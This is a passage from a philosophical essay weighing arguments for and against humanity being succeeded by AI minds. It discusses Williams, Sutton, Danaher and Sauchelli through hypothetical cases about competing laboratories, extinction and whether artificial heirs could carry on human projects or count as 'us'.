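Williams's objection applies well to this request. He cared about how a theory tells people to regard what their lives are about, and Sutton uses the phrase that Williams mocked in Sidgwick, "the point of view of the universe". A man whose village is about to be flooded for a reservoir may accept that nothing can save it, and may even agree that the country needs the water. Asking him to feel proud as he watches it flood is a further demand.

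Patel makes the more practical point that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know whether the coming change would be more like the Industrial Revolution or the Bolshevik Revolution. People can want a say in what happens to them without feeling entitled to the future because they were here first, which is the attitude Sutton warns against.

### If we don't build them, someone worse will

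Successionists can use the older chemist's argument. Hana does not want AIs to replace humanity, but a careful laboratory offers her a job designing successors. If she refuses, a careless laboratory is more likely to build them first. Suppose the careful laboratory would create a trillion minds with a welfare of 80 each, and the careless one a trillion with a welfare of 30 each. The difference in total welfare is 50 trillion. If her refusal raised the probability of the worse outcome by just one in a million, the expected loss would be 50 million. Even if taking the job would reduce her welfare from 50 to zero, she would need a multiplier of a million to be permitted to refuse.

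On the figures used earlier, with a multiplier of 10, George was permitted to refuse if he stood to lose as little as 6.5. Hana could never lose enough to be permitted to refuse, because when the numbers are this large, a tiny change in probability outweighs anything that could happen to one person. A utilitarian may accept that, but the answer then depends on whether the change in probability is really one in a million rather than one in a billion, or zero. Williams complained about people who let flimsy predictions settle a question, and few predictions are flimsier than this one.

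Hana also has the same reason as George to check what the laboratory tells her. Each laboratory can say that the others will do the work anyway, and if enough engineers believe this, their combined work makes it true, much as the groups in the experiments by Falk and colleagues made sure that the mice died. Unlike George's rival, the laboratories might be able to agree on rules that would slow them all down. Sutton's first premise suggests that they will not. That prediction may be sensible, but it is not certain, and people who repeat it confidently make agreement less likely.

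Panickssery would accept a version of Hana's argument. She says that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. She objects to *choosing* extinction for the sake of a better successor. She can therefore consistently tell Hana to take the job if the laboratory's claim is true, and to campaign against both laboratories if it isn't.

### A loss to prevent a greater one

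The argument for replacing humanity might resemble Jim's case more than George's. Jim should probably accept one death to prevent twenty, and humanity would likewise be accepting its own end to avoid losing 80 trillion units of welfare.

The comparison between Jim's choice and humanity's mostly fails. The prisoners in front of Jim already exist, are begging him to accept, and will all die if he refuses. If humanity refuses to create successors, nobody dies, no artificial mind is begging to be created, and the human line continues. A utilitarian who adds up welfare will say that missing out on a vast benefit is as bad as suffering a vast loss, but people who agree with Williams about Jim need not believe that.

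Lavazza and Vilaça imagine a case much closer to Jim's, in which climate change or incurable viruses are slowly driving humanity to extinction. They think humans collectively have great intrinsic value, and that we should therefore make successors that preserve some of it if we can't save ourselves. As in Jim's case, the loss will happen whatever anyone does, but acting saves something.

Few commitments stand in the way of doing this. Rosa may be heartbroken that she can't have children, but the artificial heirs are not why she can't. She might refuse to help because the idea disgusts her, or because she would rather spend her last years with her friends. But refusing would not protect the family she wanted.

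### Could the heirs carry on our work?

If artificial masons finished Agnes's cathedral, her walls would support a roof after all. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that making beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could add meaning to our lives. One of his reasons is that they would provide the collective afterlife whose importance Scheffler described. On this view, successors would help protect projects that depend on somebody coming after us.

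This is a good answer to some people. Agnes might not care whether the masons are human, so long as they care about the building. Knutzen thought it doesn't matter which people carry science forward, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether they are people. But Rosa wants to bring up her own child, and a machine that brought up a different child, or another machine, would not be finishing anything she had started. The language teacher is somewhere in between. An artificial speaker could keep her grandmother's grammar and jokes alive, but she may have wanted the children of her valley to tell the jokes to each other.

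The heirs would also have to want to continue the work. If we designed them only for well-being, as Shiller's argument suggests, they would care about Agnes's cathedral only if that was the best way to make their lives go well, and they might be happier building something else. If we made them love the cathedral regardless, we would be giving them commitments for our own benefit, and they might one day ask whether those commitments were really theirs. Parents face a milder form of this problem with the family business. Sutton expects that AI successors, which he calls children, will still come up with values that seem strange to their parents.

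Someone would have to choose what to pass on. Lavazza and Vilaça imagine humanoid robots that learn to imitate people's salient characteristics, and they suggest that an algorithm might be better than traditional methods at deciding which characteristics the robots need. They argue that people would struggle to agree in time, while a machine-learning system could consider all the relevant data without bias. This might be practical in an emergency, but a system that took in everyone's commitments and listed those worth keeping would be much like the channel Williams described, with a machine in the agent's place. Agnes might prefer to choose an apprentice herself, even at the risk of choosing badly.

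### Might they be "us"?

If AI successors would be part of humanity, perhaps nobody is asking humanity to step aside. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli examines what "us" means when people worry that AI could destroy us. Some writers define the group broadly. The philosopher Toby Ord says that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, his term "humanity" should include them. Hilary Greaves says that our successors' evolving into a new biological species would not in itself be a cause for concern.

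Sauchelli connects this with two theories about what kind of thing a person is. Animalists think each of us is a human organism, so an artificial mind could not be one of us however much it resembled us. On the psychological approach, we are minds or selves, and our bodies are less important. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and your mind went with it, many people would say you had gone too. On this approach, an artificial mind enough like ours might count as one of us.

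He illustrates the appeal of a broad definition by imagining that environmental damage changes our descendants so much that biologists classify them as a new species. They still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. Many people would hesitate to say that we had gone extinct. But Sauchelli points out that a useful definition must include descendants like these without including the dangerous AIs people worry about.

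Likeness alone will not do this, since a dangerous AI might speak perfect English and know all our songs. Panickssery would also require that each generation come from the last and be endorsed by it. A slow series of changes could satisfy her even if the final result looked nothing like us, whereas a machine that a company suddenly switched on would not, however human it seemed. This explains many people's reactions quite well, but it is less clear why speed should matter so much morally. A child raised abroad after her parents emigrate may be more foreign to her grandparents than some of their descendants two centuries later would have been had the family stayed, but she is still their grandchild.

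Sutton says we can choose whether to count AIs as part of humanity. Patel replies that this would not settle much, because Nazis were human too, and people would be alarmed to learn that future generations were going to be Nazis. Whether or not we called AIs human, he would want to give them robust, prosocial values, as parents try to do for their children. This seems right. Similarly, if artificial minds turned out to be kind, honest and fond of us, we would have good reason to treat them well even if animalism were true and they could never be one of us.

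Counting the successors as human would answer those who resist in the name of humanity, but it would do very little to answer Rosa. Her neighbours' children are already human, and she has never doubted that they are as good as any child she might have. She would have had the same complaint if someone had asked her to go without children so that her neighbours could have more.
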